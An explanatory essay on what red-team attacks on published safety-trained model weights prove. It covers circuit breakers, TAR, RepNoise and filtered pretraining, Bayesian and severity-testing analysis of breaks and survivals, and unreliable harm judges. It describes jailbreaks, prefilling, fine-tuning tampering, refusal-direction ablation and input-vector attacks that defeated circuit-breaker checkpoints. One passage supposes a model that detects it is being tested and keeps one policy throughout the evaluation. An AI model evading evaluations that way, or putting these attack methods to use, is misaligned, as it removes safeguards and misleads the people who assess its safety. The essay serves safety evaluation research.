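# What a Surviving or Broken Safety Checkpoint Proves

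## What is released, and what is claimed for it

A released safety checkpoint is a set of language-model weights that researchers have trained with a safety technique and then published so that others can try to defeat the protection. Outsiders download the weights, attack the model on their own machines and report whether the protection held. The best-known examples date from 2024 and 2025 and have roughly 7 or 8 billion parameters, so they are small compared with the models that the large AI companies sell. What such a test proves depends on what the researchers claimed, and the claims in a single paper may differ widely in scope.

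### Weights, checkpoints and base models

A language model produces text one small piece at a time by computing which piece is likely to come next. The computation uses a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and training adjusts them to improve the predictions on some body of text. In pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, the model learns language and general knowledge from an enormous collection of documents. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, deliberately chosen set of examples. Developers fine-tune a pretrained model so that it answers questions and refuses dangerous requests, and anyone who has the weights can fine-tune it again to remove the refusals.

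A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at some point in training. In practice it is a folder of files. For example, the security company Gray Swan AI published *Llama-3-8B-Instruct-RR* on the model-sharing site Hugging Face as four weight files, the first of them 4.98 gigabytes, and a few short configuration files. One training run can produce many checkpoints. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied eight methods for removing dangerous biological knowledge to the same model, saved each run at eight evenly spaced points and published all 64 checkpoints.

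The base model is the model to which the authors applied their technique. It is usually a chat assistant that already has refusal training, although elsewhere the phrase often means a model fresh from pretraining.

Publishing treated weights lets other researchers rerun the reported tests and add their own attacks, and it avoids disputes over whether they rebuilt the defense properly. Rebuilding can also take a lot of hardware. For a model of about 8 billion parameters, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) recommend at least eight data-center processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each in *tamper-resistance*, the code repository for one such defense. If a defense is meant for open-weight models, which anyone may download, publication also recreates the conditions in which it would be used. Nobody can recall a published file or watch what a stranger does with it, so the defense has to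 hold without further help from its makers.

### Attacks and the limits placed on them

An attacker can change the model's input or the model itself. In an input attack, commonly called a jailbreak, the attacker leaves the weights alone and searches for text that gets the model to comply with a request it should refuse. Some jailbreaks need only a chat window and a clever story, while others use the weights to calculate which string of characters will work. Prefilling is a simple variety in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer and the model continues from there.

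Tampering means changing a model's weights or its internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. Che and colleagues use the same definition. Most defenses in this field address one form of tampering, fine-tuning on harmful examples, which ordinary refusal training resists poorly. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) attributes one explanation to earlier work by Jain and colleagues: fine-tuning often adds only a thin "wrapper" over abilities that stay in place, and an attacker who removes the wrapper gets the old behavior back.

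Some attacks are near the border between input attacks and tampering. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tested their defense against an attack that optimizes the numerical vectors into which a model converts its input words. Users of a chat service can't enter such vectors, and the researchers call this an unrealistically strong threat. They also tested an attack that adds or subtracts the direction associated with refusal in the model's activations, which counts as tampering even though it leaves the weights unchanged. None of the nine attacks in their main results involves fine-tuning.

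A threat model states the goal, access, knowledge and resources of the attackers a defense is meant to stop. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2024) compares it to the certification of burglar-resistant safes. A TL-15 rating certifies only that a safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024), the paper behind the repository mentioned above, assumes an attacker who has the full weights and a bounded amount of computing, for instance enough for 500 steps of fine-tuning (a step is one adjustment of the weights). Its threat model excludes attackers with enough computing for a large fraction of the original pretraining, since they could train an unprotected model from scratch. It also excludes attackers who rely on jailbreaks.

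In *Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024), the defender picks a measure of harmfulness g and a threshold φ, and a fine-tuning attack succeeds once the attacked model M satisfies g(M) > φ. A defense is viable if crossing φ takes more training steps than the attacker has the time or computing power to run. The claim that a model "resists" attack is therefore relative to the attacker's resources, and it would still hold even though an attacker with unlimited resources may well succeed.

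The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of test requests on which a stated judge finds that it obtained the forbidden behavior. Different judges can give different rates for the same answers. Zou and colleagues used the classifier that comes with HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests and attacks, and checked its verdicts by hand. Rosati and colleagues instead averaged a classifier's harmfulness score, which runs from 0 to 1. To measure the removal of dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues counted correct answers on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a multiple-choice test of expert knowledge related to weapons work, on which blind guessing yields 25%. These figures are not directly comparable, even when a table lists them all under "after attack".

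A threat model includes what the attacker knows about the defense. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned with knowledge of how the particular defense works. In one side experiment, Zou and colleagues used a small classifier to monitor the model's activations and halt harmful answers. They state that the attacker did not know about the classifier or optimize against it, so the favorable figures from that experiment apply to an uninformed attacker.

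### Four statements of increasing reach

Suppose a lab invents a technique called Ballast and applies it to a 7-billion-parameter chat model. The lab's threat model assumes an attacker who has the weights, knows how Ballast works and can fine-tune for up to 500 steps. The attacker wins if the model then complies with more than 10% of 300 forbidden requests.

The laboratory runs six fine-tuning attacks and finds that the treated model complies with at most 4% of the requests, against 82% for the untreated one. This reported test result covers only those six attacks and does not establish what a seventh would do.

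"No attack within our threat model gets these weights above 10%" is a checkpoint claim. It covers attacks that nobody ran, including those with other training examples, other learning rates (how far each step moves the weights), or the same examples in another order. If s(W, a) is the success rate of attack a on the weights W, and A is the set of all attacks that the threat model permits, then the test result is s(W, a) ≤ 4% for six members of A. The checkpoint claim is s(W, a) ≤ 10% for every member of A, a set that no laboratory can list or run in full.

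The technique claim is that models trained with Ballast generally resist such attacks. This expands W from one folder of files to everything that competent people might produce by applying Ballast to other base models, with other data and other random starting conditions. A laboratory with one treated model has a sample of one from that population, and it chose the sample itself, possibly after discarding worse versions.

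The next claim, about deployment, is that Ballast would protect a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, in actual use. Almost everything in the original test changes. The model is far larger and knows far more. Real attackers are not limited to 500 steps, and they may want something that is not on the list of 300 requests. The developer also has to consider whether paying customers would accept Ballast's effects on the model's ordinary work. If the developer keeps the weights private, attackers lose their easiest route and the developer can use filters and monitoring, so the question is no longer quite the one the laboratory studied.

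### Four techniques and their releases

Four techniques recur in this literature. When each was first published, the evidence for it came from its authors' own tests. Outside researchers, including Qi and colleagues, later broke several of the checkpoints released with these techniques.

Circuit breakers interrupt a model while it is producing harmful text. Zou and colleagues train the model on harmful text to push its internal representations (patterns of activation) away from the original ones until the two are orthogonal, or unrelated in direction, and on harmless text to keep them close to the originals. A model that starts a harmful answer then lacks the internal state it would need to finish. They call this version of the method Representation Rerouting, which is the "RR" in the names of the two released checkpoints. One is built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the other, Gray Swan AI's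 *Mistral-7B-Instruct-RR*, on a Mistral model with 7.24 billion parameters.

Zou and colleagues report that the average attack success rate fell from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama-3, with a loss of less than 1% on tests of general ability. Their technique claim is much broader. They call the method "highly general" and "attack-agnostic", arguing that the representation behind a harmful output does not depend on which attack elicited it. They are more careful about deployment, saying only that the approach improves the chances of eventually deploying robust systems, and they restrict their conclusions to harmful content in single-turn conversations. The model card of *Llama-3-8B-Instruct-RR*, the short description that accompanies the download, includes little of this. It describes circuit breaking as "designed to prevent AI systems from generating harmful content"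 but does not specify an attacker or an attack budget, so anyone who wants to test the checkpoint claim has to assemble it from the paper.

TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) trains a model against simulated tampering. Tamirisa and colleagues first install an ordinary safeguard. They then repeatedly simulate a short fine-tuning attack, measure how well the safeguard survived, and adjust the starting weights to make the next simulated attack less effective. A second term in the objective is meant to preserve the model's other abilities. The simulated attacks last 64 steps, and most of the test attacks last 500. On the biosecurity questions of WMDP, the untreated Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 70.5%. The TAR model scored 28.1% before tampering and 35.2% on average after 26 different fine-tuning attacks, which brought the best competing method back up to 61.3%. TAR also lowered the model's score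 on unrelated knowledge from 67.3% to 54.7%.

In their abstract, Tamirisa and colleagues write that adversaries "cannot remove the safeguards even after hundreds of steps of fine-tuning". Read literally, this covers every adversary who fine-tunes for that long, but in their analysis section they report uneven resistance to fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters, and to some learning rates unlike those used in training. Qi and colleagues, working from an earlier version of the paper, recorded a different claim of resistance to 5,000 steps and 28 adversaries. Tamirisa and colleagues released their first models on August 7, 2024, then found contaminated data in one of their training sets. On October 14 they issued a replacement, Lapis Labs' *Llama-3-8B-Instruct-TAR-Bio-v2*, and asked evaluators to use it. A report that someone has "broken TAR" is therefore hard to interpret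 until it specifies which weights and which version of the claim it means. Researchers still treat TAR as a representative safeguard, as in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026).

RepNoise, or representation noising, is meant to remove the information that an attacker would need to restore harmful behavior. It trains the model to become worse at predicting harmful text, stay good at predicting harmless text, and shift its internal representations of harmful text toward random noise at every layer. Rosati and colleagues released a checkpoint built on Llama-2-7B-Chat. They reported that after fine-tuning on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples, at three learning rates, its average harmfulness score stayed between 0.08 and 0.13, while the untreated model reached 0.47 to 0.74. They ran similar experiments on a 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 model and several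 smaller Qwen models, which supports their claim about the technique better than a single checkpoint could. They cautioned that the protection extends to kinds of harm absent from the defensive training only if the examples come from the same distribution. As Qi and colleagues point out, they also acknowledged that fine-tuning with a high enough learning rate overcomes the defense.

Pretraining data is filtered before the model is trained. In *Deep Ignorance*, a project of the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) searched the training documents for terms related to biological threats. In one version they discarded every document with enough such terms, about 8% of the pretraining collection. In another they used a classifier to keep some of the flagged documents for the last phase of training. They then trained models of 6.9 billion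 parameters from scratch on the remaining documents. Strictly speaking, this technique has no base model. The nearest equivalent is a model with the same architecture and the same amount of training on unfiltered text, which they also released so that other researchers could isolate the effect of the missing documents.

O'Brien and colleagues claimed that their filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of biothreat-related text, more than ten times what their comparison defenses withstood. The claim concerns only what the model knows, and a filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied to it, for example through a search tool. The researchers found that adding circuit breakers helped with this, but that no defense they tried resisted an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents.

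Each of these techniques is distinct from the files its inventors published. The Hugging Face release *llama 3 8b cb* is a separate checkpoint made with the official circuit-breaker code on the same Llama-3 base model. The 64 models from Che and colleagues include eight that apply RepNoise to Llama-3-8B-Instruct to suppress biological knowledge. RepNoise's inventors, Rosati and colleagues, had started from Llama-2-7B-Chat and wanted a model that could not be trained to answer harmful questions in general.

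## The logic and probability of a break and a survival

A successful attack on a published file settles the claim about that file. It is harder to tell what the attack implies about the method that produced the file, because a good method can still produce a bad file. A failed attack does not settle the claim about the file or the claim about the method.

### One success against many failures

The checkpoint claim has the form "for every attack in the threat model, the defense holds", so one exception refutes it. For Ballast, the invented technique, an exception is any attack a in the permitted set A with s(W, a) > 10%. If 26 attacks fail and the 27th gets the model to comply with 60% of the forbidden requests, the claim is false. The 26 failures may help someone judge how hard the model is to break, but the claim covered every permitted attack.

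A failed attack removes one member of A and leaves the others. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the same point about software in 1972, when he wrote that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. He knew this was too strong. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, a commentary on the remark, points out that Dijkstra discussed exceptions in the same essay. For example, if a function accepts only a finite set of inputs, a programmer can try them all.

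Ballast's makers could prove a claim about their six attacks in this way, but not one about all of A. An attacker who fine-tunes on 1,000 examples can arrange them in roughly 10^2567 different orders before changing any example or the learning rate. Most of those orders would presumably produce very similar models, so one failed attack is some evidence that similar attacks would fail too. But only experiments can show how far that similarity extends, and however many attacks fail, they don't prove that the untried ones would.

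### What survival adds

Survival can still make the checkpoint claim more probable. Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, shows by how much. Let p be the probability, before any testing, that the checkpoint is robust, meaning that the checkpoint claim is true. Let d be the detection power, the probability that the testing would have found a working attack if one existed.

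If the checkpoint is robust, no permitted attack works, and the testers are certain to come back without a valid break. If it is breakable, they come back without one only when they miss it, which has probability 1 − d. Survival can therefore come about in two ways, with probabilities p and (1 − p)(1 − d). The probability that a surviving checkpoint is robust is the robust share of the total:

P(robust | no break found) = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d))

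Suppose 100 of 1,000 checkpoints are robust, so that p = 0.1. With d = 0.3, testers break 270 of the 900 weak checkpoints and miss 630. That leaves 730 survivors, 100 of them robust, so the probability that a survivor is robust is about 0.14. With d = 0.9, testers miss only 90 weak checkpoints, which leaves 190 survivors and raises that probability to about 0.53. How much "no attack succeeded" should change our opinion of a checkpoint therefore depends on how likely the testers were to break a weak one.

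The starting probability matters as much as the testing does:

| Probability before testing | After survival, d = 0.3 | After survival, d = 0.9 | After survival, d = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

Survival multiplies the odds of robustness (the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false) by 1/(1 − d), where d is the detection power. The factor is about 1.4 when d is 0.3 and 10 when d is 0.9. Raising the probability of robustness from 0.1 to 0.95 takes a factor of 171, which requires a detection power above 0.994. Few testers could defend such a figure, and estimating d at all is a separate problem.

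Nobody knows p exactly either. Engineers who assess safety-critical software, such as the protection systems of nuclear plants, have a method for this situation. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, describe an assessor who specifies only the parts of a prior that the evidence supports, then uses whichever prior consistent with those parts gives the least favorable answer. Suppose a reader can defend only the statements that p is between 0.05 and 0.3 and d is between 0.3 and 0.9. After survival, the probability of robustness is between 0.07 and 0.81, and a cautious reader would plan around 0.07. Salako and Muhammad add that a prior that is conservative for one claim may not be conservative for another.

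The survival formula assumes that a robust model never produces a break. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from the research lab of the security company APIsec, drops this assumption. Let q₁ be the probability that one run of a test elicits harm from a model of elevated risk, and q₀ the probability that it elicits harm from an acceptable one. After n independent runs without harm, the odds of elevated risk are multiplied by [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ. With q₀ = 0, q₁ = d and a single run, this factor is 1 − d, as in the survival formula. If q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, one run without harm cuts the odds to a ninth. If both rates are 0.9, a run without harm leaves the odds unchanged, because it is equally likely with either model. A high attack success rate on weak models is therefore not enough to make an attack a good test.

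Kaur also derives a result that seems to reverse the asymmetry between breaks and survivals. Suppose we use a benchmark of 520 prompts to test whether a model misbehaves on 1% of prompts or 0.5%. Finding no harmful answers provides 1.4 times as much evidence as finding exactly one. But both results favor the lower rate, because a model with a 1% rate would give about five harmful answers. This test compares two frequencies, whereas a checkpoint claim about every attack is false if even one attack succeeds. The usual asymmetry returns when Kaur considers whether a model can produce a given output under any procedure at all. Reproducing the output once is strong evidence that it can, while never seeing the output is almost no evidence that it can't if the event is rare.

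### What a break takes from the technique

A valid break reduces the probability of the checkpoint claim to zero, but the technique claim may still be true. A sound method can yield a breakable checkpoint if someone makes a coding error, stops training too early or uses contaminated data. Tamirisa and colleagues used contaminated data for their first TAR release.

Let t be the probability, before the test, that the technique is sound, and let e be the chance that a sound technique yields a breakable checkpoint through faulty implementation. To keep the algebra short, assume that testers find every weakness of that origin. Let u be the chance of a break if the technique is unsound. A break can then come from a sound technique, with probability te, or from an unsound one, with probability (1 − t)u, and so

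P(sound | break) = te / (te + (1 − t)u)

If t = 0.3, u = 0.95 and e = 0.2, the result is 0.06/(0.06 + 0.665), or about 0.08. If e is 0.6 instead, the result is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.665), or about 0.21. So two researchers who disagree only about how often good ideas are badly implemented will have quite different opinions of the technique after the same break, although both will think less of it than before. The break would have no effect only if e were as high as u.

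Defenders of a broken technique have an incentive to argue for a large e, but a large e also weakens what they can claim for the technique. If e = 0.6, most checkpoints made with a sound version of the technique are breakable, so it is hard to maintain that models trained this way "generally" resist attack. Defenders can then claim only that the technique works when someone carries it out unusually well.

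With the same numbers, a checkpoint that survived testing would have raised the probability that the technique is sound from 0.3 to 0.87 if e = 0.2, and to 0.77 if e = 0.6. These are large gains from one model, and they depend on the assumption that testers almost always expose an unsound technique. With less capable testers, the gains would have been smaller.

### Where the blame falls

The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem described the general form of this problem in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* sets out his argument. A hypothesis implies nothing observable by itself, so physicists need other assumptions to derive a prediction from it, about their instruments, the surroundings and the rest of accepted theory. When the prediction fails, they learn that the hypothesis or at least one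 of the assumptions is false, but not which.

Duhem's example was an experiment by Léon Foucault on the speed of light. The theory that light consists of particles implied that it travels faster in water than in air, but Foucault found that it travels more slowly in water. Duhem held that this refuted the particle theorists' system of optics as a whole without showing that its central idea was the mistaken part. He thought physicists could have built a different particle theory that agreed with the experiment.

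Blaming an auxiliary assumption is sometimes the right response. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led them to Neptune in 1846. They tried to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit the same way, by proposing a planet called Vulcan, but Vulcan didn't exist, and the anomaly remained unexplained until Einstein replaced Newton's theory. A researcher who blames the training run for a break may be in either position and can't tell which from the break alone.

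For a safety technique, the group of assumptions includes at least that the idea is sound, the code implements it correctly, the training data are clean and the settings suit the base model. A break shows that at least one of these assumptions is false, but not which one. Even refuting the claim about the checkpoint requires assuming that the tester attacked the right version of the weights, stayed inside the threat model and scored the answers correctly. The word "valid" in "one valid counterexample" covers these three assumptions. They are usually much easier to check than the soundness of an idea, because another tester can download the same files and repeat the attack.

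The usual objection to Duhem, and to W. V. O. Quine, who extended Duhem's argument to all knowledge, is that the argument proves less than people take from it. In a 1990 paper, Larry Laudan granted that deductive logic alone does not show which assumption is false, but he denied that every logically possible choice is therefore equally reasonable, since scientists also have ordinary principles of good reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies on Quine's behalf that those principles belong to the same web of beliefs and are also open to revision. This reply may matter for a general theory of knowledge, but it does little to help a team excuse a broken checkpoint, because the team and its critics already share most of their standards.

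Dietrich and Honenberger (2020), in *Duhem's problem revisited*, similarly distinguish a logical form of the problem from an epistemic one. In the epistemic form, researchers have further information about the assumptions, which can justify suspecting one more than another. *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) defends falsificationism, the view that science advances by trying to refute its theories, on the related ground that scientists can also test the auxiliary assumptions. A laboratory can check its data for contamination or retrain the model, and such checks are the practical way to tell a faulty implementation from an unsound idea.

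Bayesians go further and calculate how much a failed prediction should lower the probability of each assumption behind it. *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (Dorling, 1982) reconstructs a case in which nineteenth-century astronomers found that the moon's motion was speeding up in a way that Newtonian theory could not fully explain. Dorling gives the theory a prior probability of 0.9 and gives 0.6 to the auxiliary assumption that tidal friction and similar influences were too small to matter. After the conflicting observation, the theory's probability is 0.897 and the auxiliary assumption's is about 0.003. The auxiliary assumption still loses far more probability when Dorling swaps the priors, falling from 0.9 to 0.067 while the theory falls from 0.6 to 0.56.

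According to Dorling, the deciding factor is how well the theory's rivals explain the surprise. The rivals of Newton's theory explained it badly, and Dorling allots only 2% of their combined probability to those that would have predicted the effect. Ballast lacks this protection, because the rival hypothesis for a safety technique is that it doesn't work, and that hypothesis predicts a break with probability 0.95. Suppose that faulty implementation is equally likely whether or not the technique works, and that a technique that doesn't work breaks equally often with or without a fault. With e = 0.2, a break then raises the probability of faulty implementation only from 0.20 to 0.27, while the probability that the technique works drops from 0.30 to 0.08.

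The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo rejects this way of dividing the blame, arguing that the Bayesian way out of Duhem's problem is "really no way out at all". The broken-checkpoint calculation gives her objection some support. Its result rose from 0.08 to 0.21 when e changed, and the break itself doesn't determine e. Bayes's theorem keeps a researcher's opinions consistent with one another, but someone still has to find out how often competent teams get the implementation wrong.

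### Whether the test could have found a flaw

In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, Mayo (2018) sets a minimal requirement for evidence. Data that agree with a claim are not evidence for it if the method was practically guaranteed to produce agreement and had little or no ability to find flaws in the claim. She calls such cases "bad evidence, no test". A stronger principle adds that a claim gains support to the extent that it passes a test that was highly capable of finding it wrong. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) applies this principle by constructing a test that an algorithm will probably fail if it violates the property in question.

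For a released checkpoint, the capability that Mayo asks for is close to detection power. An attack that fails even against the untreated base model has little of it, so even a long list of such failures is bad evidence. Mayo separates how well tested a claim is from how probable it is. Suppose everyone trusts one checkpoint at 0.9 and nobody has attacked it, while another began at 0.1 and survived testing with detection power d = 0.9. The untested checkpoint still has the higher probability, 0.9 against 0.53. By Mayo's standard, though, only the attacked checkpoint has test evidence in its favor, and a report that gave only the two final probabilities would hide this.

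*Notes on Mayo's Notion of Severity* complains that Mayo (1996), in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, relies on the probability of a result if the hypothesis is false but for a long time gives no hint of how to compute it. This probability is hard to compute for checkpoints because "not robust" covers many conditions. The same tests could have a detection power near 1 for a model that any competent fine-tuning breaks and near 0 for a model that only a single obscure recipe breaks. A single figure for d is an average over such cases, weighted by how likely each seems. Naming the weakness is often more informative, for example by claiming a detection power of 0.9 for weakness to fine-tuning at ordinary learning rates.

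Some Bayesians also object that only the probability of the observed data matters, and that results a test might have produced but didn't are irrelevant. Mayo (2025) turns this into a criticism of the Bayes factor, the ratio of the data's probability under one hypothesis to its probability under another. She argues that the ratio stays the same when researchers change their sampling plan in ways that alter the error rate, for instance by deciding as they go when to stop. For a simple survival, the two camps have little to disagree about, because detection power d enters the Bayes factor directly through 1 − d, the probability of the observed result if the checkpoint is breakable.

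The two approaches differ more when a laboratory chooses which results to publish. Suppose it trains 20 versions of a model, all breakable, attacks each with a detection power of 0.9, and publishes one that passes. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. A reader who sees only the published model would think it had passed a demanding test, but the laboratory was very likely to have a passing model to publish however bad the technique was. Mayo compares such selection to a Texan who fires at the side of a barn and then paints a bull's-eye around the tightest cluster of holes. A Bayesian can correct for it by calculating the probability of the whole procedure, including the discarded versions, but only if the laboratory discloses them.

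### Ten failures with one tool

Testers often report how many attacks they tried, but the strength of that evidence depends on whether the attacks fail independently. Suppose each of ten attacks has a 0.3 chance of breaking a breakable checkpoint. If their failures are independent, the chance that all ten miss is 0.7¹⁰, about 0.03, so the combined detection power is 0.97. If all ten fail, the probability that the checkpoint is unbreakable rises from 0.1 to 0.80. But if the ten attacks are runs of the same fine-tuning script with different random seeds, and they succeed or fail together, ten failures are no more evidence than one. Detection power stays at 0.3, and the probability that the checkpoint is unbreakable rises only to 0.14.

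Real cases lie between these extremes, and a simple model shows where. Let c be the chance that the tool can work against this checkpoint at all, given that the checkpoint is breakable, and let r be the chance that a single run succeeds if the tool can work. The detection power of n runs is

dₙ = c(1 − (1 − r)ⁿ)

which never exceeds c, however large n becomes. With c = 0.4 and r = 0.75, one run has the same 0.3 chance of success as before. Ten runs reach almost exactly 0.4 and raise the checkpoint from 0.1 to 0.16. Most of that gain comes from the first run, and an eleventh would add practically nothing. By then the testers can be nearly sure that if a break exists, this tool won't find it.

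Failed attacks may share a simple limitation. A high enough learning rate breaks RepNoise, for instance, so ten attacks below that rate would all fail for the same reason, regardless of the seed or the order of the examples. Ten prompts from one jailbreak generator may likewise all fail because they share a style that the defense saw in training.

Statisticians in other fields also question the independence assumption. Software assessors often model a program's successes and failures as independent, like coin tosses. Salako and Muhammad note that there are often good reasons to expect them to be correlated, and cite earlier work in which small departures from independence significantly changed the conclusions. Kaur's results also require approximately independent trials. Kaur notes that a language model could violate this requirement if it inferred that it was being tested and adopted one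 policy for the whole evaluation. Every answer would then reflect that policy, and no number of prompts could reveal more about the model's safety than the policy itself does.

The obvious remedy is to use a variety of tools. Mayo gives the example of weighing herself. Before a trip, three different scales closely agree on her weight, and each shows three more pounds when she picks up three one-pound books. After the trip, all three show that she has gained at least four pounds. One scale might be faulty, but it would be a strange coincidence if all three weighed the books correctly and her incorrectly. The books matter as much as the number of scales because they show that each scale can detect a change of the relevant size. In a safety test, attacking a model known to be vulnerable with the same tools serves the same purpose.

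In the simple model, fifty runs with one tool leave the checkpoint's probability at 0.16. Splitting the same fifty runs among five tools with independent limitations, each with a 0.4 chance of being able to work, raises it to 0.59. This result again depends heavily on independence. Five tools that pass their outputs to the same scoring script share any errors in that script, and if it misclassifies compliance as refusal, all five will appear to fail.

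## When an attack counts as a break

A reported break is valid only if the attack falls within the claimed threat model and the judge scored the answers correctly. If the claim concerns useful help with something dangerous, the attacked model must also still be able to give that help.

The tester should also run the same attack on an untreated model. If the Ballast model complies with 60% of forbidden requests and the untreated model complies with 95%, the Ballast model has exceeded its 10% limit, but Ballast still blocked some requests. If the Ballast model does no better than the untreated one, Ballast gave no measurable protection against that attack.

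### Judges that see harm where there is none

The judge is usually another language model. The judges that come with HarmBench and similar tools agreed closely with human raters when their developers validated them. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested such judges on answers produced by five kinds of attack on four open-weight models. People rated 6,642 of the answers that one automatic judge had flagged as harmful, and considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful.

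The researchers built a sample from these answers with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones and tested four other judges on it, which on average did little better than chance. The HarmBench classifier, which Zou and colleagues had used for circuit breakers, correctly classified 45% of the answers that one Llama model gave to unmodified requests. These figures overstate the error rate over a whole test run, because the sample contained only answers that one judge had already flagged, so it had few of the plain refusals that any judge can recognize. But a claimed break consists of flagged answers, so the 22% is the more relevant number.

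False positives inflate the measured success rate most when an attack makes many attempts at each request. Best-of-N attacks send up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of a request and count a success if the judge flags any of the answers. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in 10,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.9%. The attack would then appear to succeed on nearly every request, even if the model never complied. In one comparison, *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplied each attack's reported success rate by the share of flags that were correct, and best-of-N went from the highest rate to the lowest.

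Adding more judges doesn't solve this, since on some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. Collecting several flagged answers per request and having people read a sample of them helps more. The audit could not measure how often judges miss a real success, because people rated only flagged answers. It also included no defended models. The researchers warn that circuit breakers may make judging even harder, because they train a model to produce incoherent text once a harmful answer begins.

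### Answers that are no use to the attacker

The human raters in that audit scored the model's willingness to comply, so they counted even instructions that would fail in practice as harmful. That scoring is appropriate for testing a claim that a model refuses forbidden requests, but not a claim that it gives no real help to someone building a weapon, because an attack that gets past the refusal can also damage the model's reasoning.

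Few testers can check whether instructions for a weapon would work. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided the problem by teaching models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics, and then jailbreaking them. They define the jailbreak tax as

JTax = (BaseUtil − JailUtil) / BaseUtil

where BaseUtil is the accuracy of the model before it learned to refuse, and JailUtil is its accuracy on the questions that it answers under attack. If accuracy falls from 90% to 45%, the tax is 50%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku they relied on the model's own safety training and reworded the problems to be about bombs. To make sure that the rewording itself hadn't made a problem harder, they kept only those that the model could still solve when the bombs became unicorns or something equally harmless.

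Attacks with similar success rates reduced the model's accuracy by very different amounts. Giving the model many examples of compliance in the prompt reduced its accuracy only slightly, while attacks in which another language model rewrote the request reduced accuracy on mathematics by up to 92%. A tester who counted only non-refusals would have rated these attacks about equally.

Jailbreaks reduce performance less in stronger models. Zhu, Wang and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2026) ran 28 jailbreaks on five science benchmarks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its performance on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking effort lost 7.7%. Performance fell less on questions that mainly require recall than on those that require reasoning. The study covers only input attacks on one company's models, so it does not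 establish how much performance a model loses through fine-tuning. But it suggests that useless answers from a jailbroken 7-billion-parameter checkpoint are poor evidence that the same attack would be harmless on a larger model.

### The circuit-breaker models under a stronger attack

Whether an attack counts as a break of the 2024 circuit-breaker models depends on which claim the tester is testing. Zou and colleagues reported results for an attack on the model's input vectors that pushes the model to begin its answer by agreeing. It succeeded on 92.1% of requests against the untreated Mistral model and 80.4% against the untreated Llama-3. With circuit breakers, the rates were 15.7% and 9.6%.

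Two outside researchers, Schwinn and Geisler, improved the attack but kept the original code, evaluation script and HarmBench judge. Their attack success rate was 100% on both released models. Because the evaluation was unchanged, the difference in results must come from the attack.

They also checked the judge by hand. Among 20 randomly chosen outputs, they found one false positive, on a request for which several other outputs were real successes. Among 20 outputs that the judge had scored as failures, they found three successes. The check is rough, since one error in 20 is compatible with a false-positive rate as high as 25%. But even that rate would leave the result far above 15.7%, and the repeated successes on single requests make false positives less likely to matter much.

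Whether the attack lies inside the threat model is less obvious. Schwinn and Geisler themselves call this kind of access unrealistic for closed systems, and Zou and colleagues expressed a similar reservation. However, Zou and colleagues also put the attack in their main results and described such attacks as "proxies for worst-case assumptions about attacker capabilities". Researchers who offer an attack's low success rate as evidence of robustness are making a claim about that attack, which a better version of the attack can refute.

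The new result therefore refutes the claim that these two checkpoints withstand attacks on their input vectors. It also counts against describing the method as "attack-agnostic" and against the claim that circuit breakers remove a model's ability to produce harmful outputs. An attacker who gets harmful answers to every request without changing the weights has shown that the model still has that ability.

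A successful attack on input vectors doesn't change the success rates measured for text attacks, such as the 2.5% for an automated search for adversarial strings on Llama-3. Circuit breakers could still make a closed chat service harder to abuse. Fine-tuning is an easier way for someone with the weights to remove a model's refusals, so on an open checkpoint the attack is mainly useful for diagnosis.

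The improved attack also reached 100% success on undefended models, so the defense did not lower the success rate. It could still have made the attack harder to carry out. If the attack needed ten times as many optimization steps on the defended models, a claim that the defense increases the attacker's effort might still hold.

The original attack did well on the untreated models, which is the usual way to check that an attack works at all. But it was too weak to find the treated models' vulnerability. Success against an untreated model shows that the attack's code runs properly and its aim makes sense, but not that the attack can get around the obstacle the defense adds.

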